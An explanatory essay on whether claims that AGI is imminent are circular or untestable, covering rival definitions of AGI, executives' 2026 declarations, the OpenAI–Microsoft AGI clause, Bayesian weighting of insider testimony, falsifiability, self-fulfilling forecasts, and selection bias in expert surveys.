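# Are claims that AGI is imminent circular or uncheckable? The evidence behind expert belief

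## What the objection says and what it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Researchers have argued for decades over whether anyone can build one, and when. During 2026, several leaders of the largest AI companies began to say publicly that AGI was very close or had already arrived. Most listeners can't test such a claim themselves, so they rely on what experts think. Much of the dispute is therefore now about whether expert opinion on this question counts as evidence.

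Critics make two complaints, often together, about the claim that AGI is imminent. One is that the experts believe AGI is near because that belief led them to become experts. People who think AGI is close have much more reason to join a company whose stated purpose is to build it than people who think it is a century off or a confused idea. When a journalist later asks the staff of those companies what they expect, hiring has already largely determined the answer. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the belief being studied also influenced who joined the group.

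The other complaint is that the experts have seen evidence that outsiders aren't allowed to see. AI companies use some models internally for months before releasing them, and never release others. A researcher who says the next model changes everything may be honest, but outsiders still have no evidence to examine.

Critics sometimes call all of this a tautology, though no single author seems to have introduced the term to the debate. Strictly, a tautology is a statement that is true by the meaning of its words, and "AGI will arrive by 2028" is not one. In a looser sense, a tautology is a claim whose support already assumes it. This sense fits the complaint about selection reasonably well, but not the complaint about access, since secret evidence can be excellent evidence.

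The two complaints also need different answers. To meet the complaint about selection, one can poll people who entered the field for other reasons, or check how the believers' earlier forecasts turned out. Neither requires access to a company. To meet the complaint about access, a company has to let an outsider in, or publish something that outsiders can check without the model. A sceptic might take a job at an AI company, spend a month with an unreleased model and change her mind. Selection cannot explain her new belief, because she came in doubting, but outsiders still cannot check her reasons. If a lifelong believer cites only public test results, outsiders can check the evidence, though selection might explain the belief. The usual defence of insiders, that they believe because of what they have seen, raises the complaint about access.

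Neither complaint, if it is right, shows that AGI is far away. It only lowers the weight of the testimony.

### Four meanings of AGI, and one model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this definition into two conditions: the system must be capable across many kinds of work, and it must do that work without a person directing every step.

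The older research sense of AGI is less about jobs. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser traces it to a small group of researchers in the 1990s, when talking about real thinking machines could end a career. They wanted generality, rather than a program that could only play chess. Human-level ability had no special place in the idea, and Ben Goertzel, one of the pioneers, calls it an arbitrary point. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate.

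The largest surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about a different concept, "high-level machine intelligence", which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition differs from the one in OpenAI's charter by requiring every task rather than "most", and by including cost and manual work.

In a leaked agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to a financial measure, a system's ability to generate $100 billion in profit. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call this a much better-defined measure. They have a point, though a system's profits would reveal little about its intelligence.

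Now take GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, and ask whether it is AGI.

In the older sense, the answer can be yes. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the day already qualified as AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. If they are right, Astra is AGI, and so were models several generations older. But the veterans of that research community disagree with one another. Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the whole internet first. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark.

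Nobody has shown that Astra meets the charter definition of AGI. It can fill out forms, update records, build a website and troubleshoot software largely on its own, which is evidence of autonomy. There is less evidence that it meets the part about most economically valuable work. OpenAI has its own test of such work, GDPval, with tasks from 44 occupations, but it published no GDPval score for Astra at the launch. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, a newsletter piece very hostile to the company, heavily emphasizes the omission but fairly acknowledges that GDPval grades one-off tasks rather than jobs that someone holds for months, and that a high score would not have proved AGI and a missing score does not disprove it.

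Astra falls well short of the survey definition, because "every task" includes plumbing, which a system that works through a computer screen cannot do. The $100 billion threshold stopped applying in April 2026, when OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal so that the payments between them no longer depend on technical progress.

So people who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether it is AGI, clearly not AGI, or unproven, depending on which of these definitions they use. Whether companies have redefined the term to suit themselves is a separate dispute. The problem affects every expert poll and every claim that AGI has arrived, because "AGI by 2028" is a different forecast under each definition.

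### Who claims what in late 2026

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing on Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI's launch materials, however, made no formal claim of AGI. According to Android Authority, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and declined to declare it on the company's behalf, but added that for him personally, "I do think we're there". Only days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed the term as at best "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*). The Swiss newspaper Blick concluded in *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* that as long as AGI is a feeling, nobody can refute it.

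Brockman had been more specific earlier in the year. He put himself "70 to 80% there" and expected, within a couple of years, an AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. R&D World reported this alongside an even more modest standard from Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who said that AGI had already been achieved. His example was an AI agent that makes a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

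Other executives prefer to talk about "the singularity", which is a different claim. AGI describes what a system can do, while the singularity is a point beyond which people can no longer predict or control where technology goes, usually because AI has begun to improve itself. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity stood in the foothills of the singularity. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Elon Musk said in the summer that it had arrived, and Altman said the same a few weeks later. Huang, who was relaxed about AGI, dismissed the singularity talk as made up.

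The claims grew larger in the autumn. In October Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind research scientist, said that superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, could be a year to eighteen months away. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two days later Musk replied to a post about the proof, writing, as quoted in Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity". El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* notes that he named no model and offered no specific evidence.

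Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, did offer an argument the same day. He wrote that nothing in human intellectual history compares with proving the Riemann hypothesis, so a machine that can help prove it has more raw intelligence than nearly any other field requires. In his view, AI falls short in other fields because it lacks specialised knowledge, context and know-how. Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals* quotes him adding that models will soon be able to automate AI research.

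Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Musk with the example of driving. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but companies with billions of hours of recorded driving to train on still have no car that drives itself everywhere in all conditions. Readers replied that the teenager has had 17 years of training and that driverless taxis already carry paying customers, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'*. The disagreement seems to be about whether intelligence is one quantity. If it is, Wang's inference from mathematics to everything else is reasonable. If there is "no single ladder", as Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney put it, then a proof is evidence only of the ability to prove things. LeCun's example counts against the survey definition and Musk's claim, but hardly against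 the claim made by Brockman, whose AGI only has to use a computer.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, the most persistent dissenter, complains that none of the executives announcing the singularity has defined it, and he does not expect it this decade. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up a list of ten tasks that an AGI should do as well as the best human experts. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* describes the list, which includes writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, drafting persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Marcus's claim can be checked against this list, whereas Musk's post offers no such test. But the list sets a far higher standard than OpenAI's charter, and hardly any individual human would meet it, so Marcus and Brockman may be answering different questions when one says no and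 the other says yes.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna object to the question itself. In a 2025 essay, they argue that AGI refers to no particular imminent technology and that its definitions mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. The contract with Microsoft is fair evidence for the second claim. But their argument is about the word and how people use it, so test results, including those published since the essay, don't bear on it much either way.

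### What public science asks for

Scientists want roughly four things before they treat a result as established, none of them specific to AI. They want the method described closely enough that a stranger could follow it, which makes it harder to choose the measure of success after seeing the result. They want the data open to inspection, including the individual successes and failures behind an average, so that readers can find mistakes the original researchers missed. They want somebody else to repeat the work and get the same answer, which makes luck a less likely explanation. And they want people with no stake in the outcome to review it, to guard against bias from money or enthusiasm.

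An AI model's test score also depends on the software around the model. On one test of unfamiliar puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on whether the setup let it keep its reasoning between moves. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) discusses a November interview in which Marcus made the related accusation that companies now wrap their models in a great deal of conventional programming and let the public believe the results come entirely from larger models.

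When Astra launched, Blick pointed out that the main figures came from OpenAI and that a broad independent evaluation was still outstanding, but anyone who pays for access can try to repeat the work. Outsiders can't do that with a model that exists only inside the company. On 1 December, Altman told a conference in Las Vegas that the next generation of models would be "like the smartest thing in the universe", as reported in TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing*. He may be right, but he gave no method or data that others could use to check the claim.

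The day before, OpenAI had made a slightly more concrete promise. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that, in an essay on limits to superintelligence, the company said it would publish its progress over time on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to the article, perplexity is OpenAI's closest approximation to a model's IQ. The results would be a self-report, a measurement that a company makes and publishes about its own models. Outsiders could follow the number but could not repeat the measurement on a model they cannot use.

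The Riemann proof is different because a reader can check it without access to whatever produced it. Giella's *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (2026) still described Alpöge's work as unchecked on 23 November, a day after Musk and Wang had drawn their conclusions from it. By 27 November, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) was calling the proof machine-verified, meaning that a computer program had checked its steps. Such a check helps establish whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't show how much of the proof Claude found and how much Alpöge steered. For that, the public has mainly Alpöge's own account, in which he guided the model at first and it then began to leave him in awe.

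## When a belief about imminent AGI is circular, untestable or self-fulfilling

People who call belief in imminent AGI a tautology may have any of four faults in mind. A company may define AGI so loosely that its own announcement makes the claim true. Experts may say AGI is near regardless of the evidence. Forecasters may word a prediction so that no event could count against it. And people who expect AGI may spend so much money on it that their expectation helps bring it about. Each fault needs its own remedy, and a claim with any of them can still be true.

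### AGI by declaration

For some years OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract whose terms depended on whether AGI existed. Public reporting indicates that OpenAI initially had the power to decide this, according to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a preprint about who gets to write and certify definitions of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), traces how the terms changed. When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", and Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI existed. The only public definition of AGI was in OpenAI's charter, which includes no test for whether it has been reached.

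Under that clause, AGI would have existed for the purposes of the contract once OpenAI declared it, whatever the technology could do, at least until Microsoft challenged the declaration in court. Declaring AGI would also have freed OpenAI's technology from Microsoft's claims, so OpenAI had a motive to do it early. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI never made the declaration.

The $100 billion profit test came from a 2023 agreement between the two companies. Under it, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profit to which its earliest investors were entitled. This definition isn't circular, and accountants could check most of it. But because the systems only had to be able to earn that sum, someone would still have had to estimate future profits.

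In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products through 2032 either way. OpenAI could therefore no longer certify its own claim, but the companies named no panel members in the announcement and gave no definition for them to apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, they said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

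Two months later the companies rewrote the deal. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", and the announcement didn't mention AGI. Willison concludes that the clause is dead, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that it is gone. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) also reports that there is no longer a panel, or any duty on OpenAI to announce AGI. That may well be right, but the companies' announcement doesn't confirm it, and Aguilera Briones points out that the public materials leave open whether the panel still exists. So when Brockman welcomed everyone to the AGI era in September, his statement didn't affect the payments between the two companies and, as far as outsiders can tell, nobody had to verify it.

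By then OpenAI had set itself a target with a similar weakness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*, Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" when they get there. Setting a date doesn't make a forecast much easier to check if the forecaster writes the definition after seeing the result.

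Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, that current language models already are AGI. They define AGI informally as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In passages that appear in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" but argue that people recognise clear cases without one, for example that humans have general intelligence and pocket calculators don't.

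Chen and colleagues sort their evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by text alone. In one 2025 test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The middle tier is expert work, such as performing at gold-medal level in olympiads and solving PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues say the models have reached the lower two tiers and argue that requiring the top one would be unfair, since hardly any individual human reaches it.

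This argument isn't circular, because the definition comes before the evidence and a system that couldn't hold a conversation would fail it. But Daniel Story, a commenter in the Daily Nous discussion, pointed out a possible shift in the definition. Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do, but when critics bring up physical abilities, they dismiss the requirement as a bias in favour of humans. This changes the definition only if controlling a body is a cognitive task. Chen and colleagues think it isn't, and they cite Stephen Hawking, whose physical limitations didn't reduce his intelligence.

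Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*, and Marcus posted a longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They accuse Chen and colleagues of redefining AGI, which they say originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. In their view, a string of high test scores doesn't establish that competence. They also say current models lack persistent goals, have trouble with long chains of work, and depend heavily on people to set up tasks and correct mistakes. Anyone can test for most of these shortfalls, and a model could pass the tests.

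Another part of the reply is harder to test. The three argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour, so similar behaviour alone gives no insight into whether a machine has judgment or can reliably generalise. If they mean this strictly, no performance could show that a machine is intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin puts the point more carefully in the Daily Nous discussion. An enormous look-up table could in principle give a sensible answer to every typed question, and nobody would call it intelligent, so for him output alone is never enough. But he would weigh all the available information, including how the system came about. A quick glance is enough to identify fruit in a grocery store, but not if you know that people have been making convincing fakes. On his view the same answer is better evidence of intelligence from an unaided person than from a computer,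 and somebody who learned more about how the computer works could reasonably change their mind.

AGI also probably never had one original meaning to change. Aguilera Briones cites a survey from about two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. In the same preprint, Aguilera Briones uses several types of definition to evaluate the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can pass if AGI is about task performance. It fails if AGI requires the full mental profile of an educated adult, because the models had severe gaps in long-term memory. It also fails if AGI means learning new skills efficiently. Under an economic definition, the answer is unknown without evidence that machines are replacing labour on a broad scale. A single author chose the definitions and did the scoring. The evidence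 dates from 2024 and 2025, before Astra, so some of these verdicts may be out of date.

### Testimony that would come anyway

Suppose everyone agrees on a definition of AGI, and an employee of an AI company says that AGI is near. To decide how much this should matter, a listener who hasn't seen what the employee has seen needs to know how likely the employee would be to say it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the listener's earlier odds that AGI is near by this ratio gives the new odds.

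Suppose the listener starts with a 10% probability that AGI is near, or odds of 1 to 9. The employee would say "near" with probability 0.9 if AGI were near and 0.6 if it weren't, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 9, or 1 to 6, which is a probability of about 14%. The testimony is therefore weak evidence. The table shows the results under other assumptions, always starting from 10%.

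| What the listener hears | Probability if AGI is near | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One insider says "near" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| One insider says "near" and is equally likely to say it either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| Ten insiders say "near", each on separate evidence | 0.35 | 0.006 | about 58 | 87% |
| Ten insiders say "near" after one shared demonstration | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
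| One insider says "not near" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 3% |

These numbers are only illustrations, and the 0.6 is the hard one to estimate. There are good reasons to think it is high. If the complaint about selection is right, companies mostly hire people who already expect AGI, and executives who are raising money have a reason to sound confident. But there are also reasons to think it is below 0.9. A company that keeps promising AGI and never delivers it eventually loses the trust of customers and investors. Insiders also disagree with one another. Huang said there was no chance of a hundred thousand AI agents building Nvidia, and Altman reportedly ridiculed the term AGI days before his company's president embraced it.

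The last row also shows that if insiders say "near" most of the time whatever the facts are, an insider who says "not near" is much more informative than one who agrees with the rest. In the example, one dissenter lowers the probability from 10% to about 3%, while one believer raises it only to 14%.

The number of people matters much less than the number of separate pieces of evidence behind them. The ten insiders in the third row each ran their own experiment, and their mistakes are unrelated. The ten in the fourth row all watched the same demonstration, and either all of them were convinced or none were. If the demonstration was misleading, it misled all ten. Real companies are presumably somewhere in between, since colleagues use the same internal models and talk to each other. If the ten insiders had seen three separate demonstrations, the listener would end up at about 27%. An open letter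 with a thousand signatures could therefore be weaker evidence than three people who have never met and have each tested a different system.

An insider's claim is stronger evidence when it is specific. An insider can easily say "AGI is near" whether or not it is true. Falsely claiming that an unreleased model had designed a particular working chip without help would be riskier, because colleagues would know and the truth might come out. Suppose an insider would say something that specific with probability 0.3 if AGI were near and 0.05 if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 6, which raises the listener's probability that AGI is near from 10% to 40%.

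Researchers can make the same mistake when they interpret experiments. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues wrote *Position* (2024), a conference paper, to oppose claims about AGI that they consider unscientific. They discuss a finding by Gurnee and Tegmark that went viral in 2023. Gurnee and Tegmark gave a language model the names of places and applied linear probes, which are simple statistical models that try to read a quantity from a neural network's internal activity. The probes could predict where on Earth the places were. Gurnee and Tegmark at first claimed that such language models learn literal maps of the world, but they worded a later version more carefully.

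Altmeyer and colleagues tested whether a system with no understanding could produce the same result. They fed a small, untrained neural network data about places, including noisy coordinates and many random numbers, and a probe still recovered a rough map. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because their network received coordinates as inputs, whereas a language model has to learn geography from text.

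Altmeyer and colleagues' other test is more convincing. They took a language model that other researchers had trained to classify statements by the US central bank, and found that probes on it could predict inflation to some degree. They then gave the model invented sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds. The predicted inflation rose and fell with the number of birds, though somewhat less than it did with sentences about prices. If the model had understood the economy, the number of birds should not have affected the predictions. So the probes' success at predicting inflation was probably almost as likely without that understanding as with it, which means the likelihood ratio was not far above 1.

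They relate this to confirmation bias, in which researchers ask how likely a result is if their hypothesis is true but forget to ask how likely it is if the hypothesis is false. Their remedy is a severe test, one that the hypothesis would probably fail if it were wrong. They also put the burden of proof on whoever claims AGI. This seems fair for the claim that AGI has arrived, but it is less helpful with forecasts, because "no AGI before 2045" is also a strong claim that needs some evidence.

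### Predictions that nothing could refute

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in the 1930s that a theory counts as scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it. His favourite example was Einstein's theory of gravity. Einstein predicted that starlight would bend by a definite amount as it passed the sun, so the astronomers who measured it in 1919 could have proved him wrong. Popper contrasted this with the psychoanalysts of his youth in Vienna. They could explain a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one equally well, which Popper came to see as a weakness.

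Some predictions about AGI are easy to test. Smith (2022), in *Chatbots*, quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as predicting in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist within "three to eight years". By the end of 1978, this was clearly wrong. If AGI is a "spiritual concept", as Brockman put it, nobody will ever be able to show that a prediction of its arrival was wrong.

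In practice, refutation is less clear-cut than Popper's example suggests. The physicist Pierre Duhem, and later the philosopher W. V. Quine, pointed out that nobody ever tests a theory by itself. A prediction follows from the theory together with side assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus wasn't moving as Newton's laws implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory, assumed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin looked there and found Neptune. Le Verrier later tried to explain Mercury's unexpected motion the same way, but the planet he proposed, which became known as Vulcan, doesn't exist. Mercury's orbit made sense only after Einstein had replaced Newton's theory.

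Blaming a side assumption isn't always cheating. Both times Le Verrier did it, he gave other astronomers something to look for. A forecaster whose date for AGI has passed might say that chips were scarcer than expected, or that governments slowed the companies down. Outsiders can look into both claims. She might also say that she had meant a narrower kind of AGI all along, which people can at least compare with what she wrote. The worst excuse is that AGI arrived on time but the company has kept it to itself. Outsiders can't check this while unreleased models are secret, and it could save any forecast, so a forecaster who relies on it has made her forecast untestable.

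The best-known abuse is to keep predicting that AGI is five years away. Someone who says "within five years" in 2015 and again in 2020 has made two predictions, and the first was wrong if AGI hadn't arrived by 2020. People should change their forecasts when they learn something, but they should also count the ones that failed.

Many careful forecasters give probabilities instead of dates, which makes Popper's standard hard to apply. If someone gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and it doesn't come, they can say they thought it probably wouldn't. Someone who said 2% can say the same, and even someone who said 60% may just have been unlucky. No single outcome refutes any of these forecasts. Popper knew of this problem and thought scientists should agree to treat extremely improbable results as refutations.

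We can test a forecaster's probabilities when there are many of them. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 20% chance, about twenty should happen, and if sixty do, something is wrong with the forecasts. AGI's first arrival will happen at most once, so it can't be tested this way on its own. But people who forecast AGI often also make forecasts about next year's models, and anyone can score those forecasts.

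Even the forecast of AGI itself can gradually lose credibility without being strictly refuted. If one forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving in each five-year period and another gives it 5%, twenty years without AGI would be about 6% likely on the first view and about 81% likely on the second. A listener who initially found both views equally credible should by then favour the second by about 13 to 1.

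Sceptics can make their position just as safe from refutation. If we take the title of the 2024 blog post *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* as a definition, no machine could ever meet it, because anything a machine does would stop counting as intelligence. "AGI isn't here" would then be true by definition, and it would be no more informative about machines than a declaration by OpenAI under the old contract.

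Hardly anybody defends such a definition openly, but it's easy to drift into. Some people once thought that a machine would need something like general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997, they learned that chess didn't require general intelligence, and it was reasonable to look for a better test. A sceptic can honestly change tests like this a few times. After that, it is fair to ask the sceptic to say in advance which result would change their mind.

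This question applies to Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They write that language models' correct proofs for some open problems do not change their assessment, because the models mostly searched through and recombined existing techniques, and because some of the problems had stayed open through obscurity rather than difficulty. This is a sensible view of those proofs, but they don't mention any proof that would change their assessment. Marcus and Brundage's list of ten tasks is better in this respect, because Marcus would plainly lose the argument if one machine did all ten.

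Another mistake is to declare the believers refuted too early. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser on AI at the White House, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". That was reasonable if "imminent" meant within months. But it usually means within a few years, and that deadline hadn't passed, so one company's weak release could only make imminent AGI less likely. Suppose such a release had a 40% chance of happening if AGI was less than five years away and a 60% chance if it wasn't. Then someone who had put the chance of AGI within five years at 50% should have lowered it to 40%.

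### Belief that helps to make itself true

The sociologist Robert Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in a 1948 essay, using the example of a sound bank that is rumoured to be about to fail. Depositors rush to take their money out, the bank can't pay them all at once, and it fails. Merton defined the term as a false belief about a situation that leads people to behave in a new way, which makes the belief true. He added that believers will point to the outcome as proof that they were right from the beginning.

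Technological forecasts can work similarly. Since the 1990s, Harro van Lente and other scholars in the sociology of expectations have studied how a promise turns into an obligation. Once enough companies and funders accept that a technology is coming, a research director has to justify ignoring it. She funds it partly because she expects her competitors to, and they reason the same way about her.

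Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for another decade. In 1975 he revised the rate to a doubling every two years. By the 1990s the chip industry was publishing shared roadmaps that set out the performance each generation of equipment would need to reach, and by what year. Suppliers of lenses, chemicals and machines planned for those dates because everyone else did. The trend held for so long partly because thousands of engineers worked to keep up with it.

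Something like this is probably happening with AGI. In its October 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of cloud computing. Demand from people who already pay for ChatGPT explains part of that order, though nobody outside the companies can say how much. But a company that expected AI to stay roughly as it is would have little reason to buy so much. The computing power lets researchers train larger models and run more experiments, the results attract more investors, and their money pays for more computing power.

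A self-fulfilling forecast can still be correct. If AGI arrives in 2029 partly because people in 2025 expected it and paid for it, those people were right. The problem is using the forecast as evidence when the reasoning is circular. Investors may put money in because the experts are confident, while the experts are confident because of all the money coming in. Neither group has then learned from the other whether the technology can work. Expectations can also delay AGI. If investors lose confidence, funding falls and AGI takes longer to arrive, and if a forecast of AGI frightens governments into stopping the work, it makes the predicted outcome less likely.

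Merton's bank fails simply because its depositors lose confidence, but AGI requires a method that works, and investors' confidence can't make up for the lack of one. In the mid-2000s, for example, processor clock speeds largely stopped climbing because faster chips would have overheated, even though the industry still wanted faster chips and had plenty of money.

AI research has its own example in the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort that the Japanese government launched in 1982 to build intelligent computers based on formal logic. It frightened Western governments into starting their own programmes. It produced some respectable research on parallel computing, but no machines that reasoned like people. Money can pay for more researchers and more attempts, which improves the chance that somebody finds the missing idea, if there is one, but it can't determine when. Investment on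 today's scale is therefore decent evidence that AGI is imminent for someone who already believes that larger versions of current methods will be enough, but it should do much less to persuade Marcus, who thinks that something is missing.

### How much of this is tautology

Only two of the positions discussed here are true by definition. One is a declaration of AGI under the early terms of the OpenAI–Microsoft contract, if those terms really required nothing more than OpenAI's say-so. The other is the claim that machines aren't intelligent, when intelligence is defined as whatever machines can't do. A forecast that nobody can refute isn't a tautology, because it could be false without anyone finding out. A self-fulfilling forecast isn't one either, because it comes true only if people act on it and the technology works.

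When critics call the belief circular, they are usually objecting to the testimony of insiders, which is weak evidence rather than circular reasoning. How weak it is depends mostly on how often insiders would say AGI was near even if it weren't. Nobody can estimate that rate from the testimony alone, but one way to get a rough idea is to ask people who came to the subject for other reasons.

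## Surveys: who is asked and how selection moves the answer

Selection can change an average a lot, even when everyone is sensible and honest. Imagine 1,000 people who know equally much about AI. Half expect AGI in 20 years and half in 60, so the average is 40. People who think AI will succeed soon are keener to work on it, so 40% of the first group enter the field and only 10% of the second. The field then consists of 200 people who expect AGI in 20 years and 50 who expect it in 60. A survey of the field gives an average of 28 years instead of 40, purely because of who joined.

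The 750 people who stayed out now average 44 years, because many of the optimists have left. If the pollster compares them with the field, she finds a gap of 16 years. The field is 12 years more optimistic than the whole thousand, and the outsiders are four years more pessimistic, so the outsiders aren't a neutral baseline either.

Sorting can also happen twice. Suppose AI companies recruit from the field in the same way, taking 40% of the optimists and 10% of the rest. They would then employ 80 people who say 20 years and five who say 60, for an average of about 22. The optimists' share would have risen from 50% initially to 80% in the field and 94% at the companies. Anyone who knew the entry rates could correct for this by giving the underrepresented group more weight, but the rates are unknown because nobody has a list of the people who considered AI research and decided that it was hopeless.

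AI Impacts, a research project that studies forecasts about AI, tried to estimate the real-world size of this effect from public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Selection bias from optimistic experts* reports that the median AGI researcher in that dataset was about two decades more optimistic than the median researcher in other areas of AI. AI researchers were in turn more optimistic than people outside the field.

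The samples are tiny. Since 2000, the dataset has 13 statements from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else, all made before today's language models. AI Impacts also concedes that the gap between the two groups of researchers could come from expertise, since people who work on AGI may know more about it, or from wishful thinking. It therefore treats two decades as roughly the most that selection could account for. This is a sensible way to use weak data, but it doesn't show whether selection accounts for twenty years or only two.

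### Asking everyone who publishes

AI Impacts and its collaborators have polled AI researchers in general four times. For the 2023 round, they found working email addresses for 18,459 of the researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2022. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 people answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. Each could claim $50, which the organisers decided to offer everyone after a pilot comparing paid and unpaid invitations.

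The main question was about high-level machine intelligence, the standard that covers every task. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, if science continues without major disruption.

These dates come from an average of many curves, and few respondents may have given anything close to them. Each respondent gave three years, each paired with a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress* that this kind of curve, which an earlier survey also used, always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a researcher who thinks machines may never get there. This mostly affects dates far in the future, but it means the average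 doesn't reflect the views of the most thorough sceptics.

Selection can affect the results even when a survey invites a broad list of people, because 85% of those invited didn't answer. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit because they disliked the questions. Her team also looked up details of many who hadn't replied. Women, researchers with more than 1,000 citations, and people with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely to take part. Since the last group expects high-level machine intelligence sooner, correcting for its lower response rate would make the forecast date earlier.

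Most of Grace's defence concerns the survey's questions about the risk of human extinction, and it works less well for the questions about dates. Someone who finds all talk of AI's future tiresome could have deleted the email because of those few words, and looking up that person's citations wouldn't reveal this. The $50 helps, since it gives bored people a reason to answer too.

AI Impacts sent out the most recent round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, or 10%. After removing people invited by mistake, they analysed 1,580. The even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence was now 2042. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies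 publish less and less at the venues that supplied the names.

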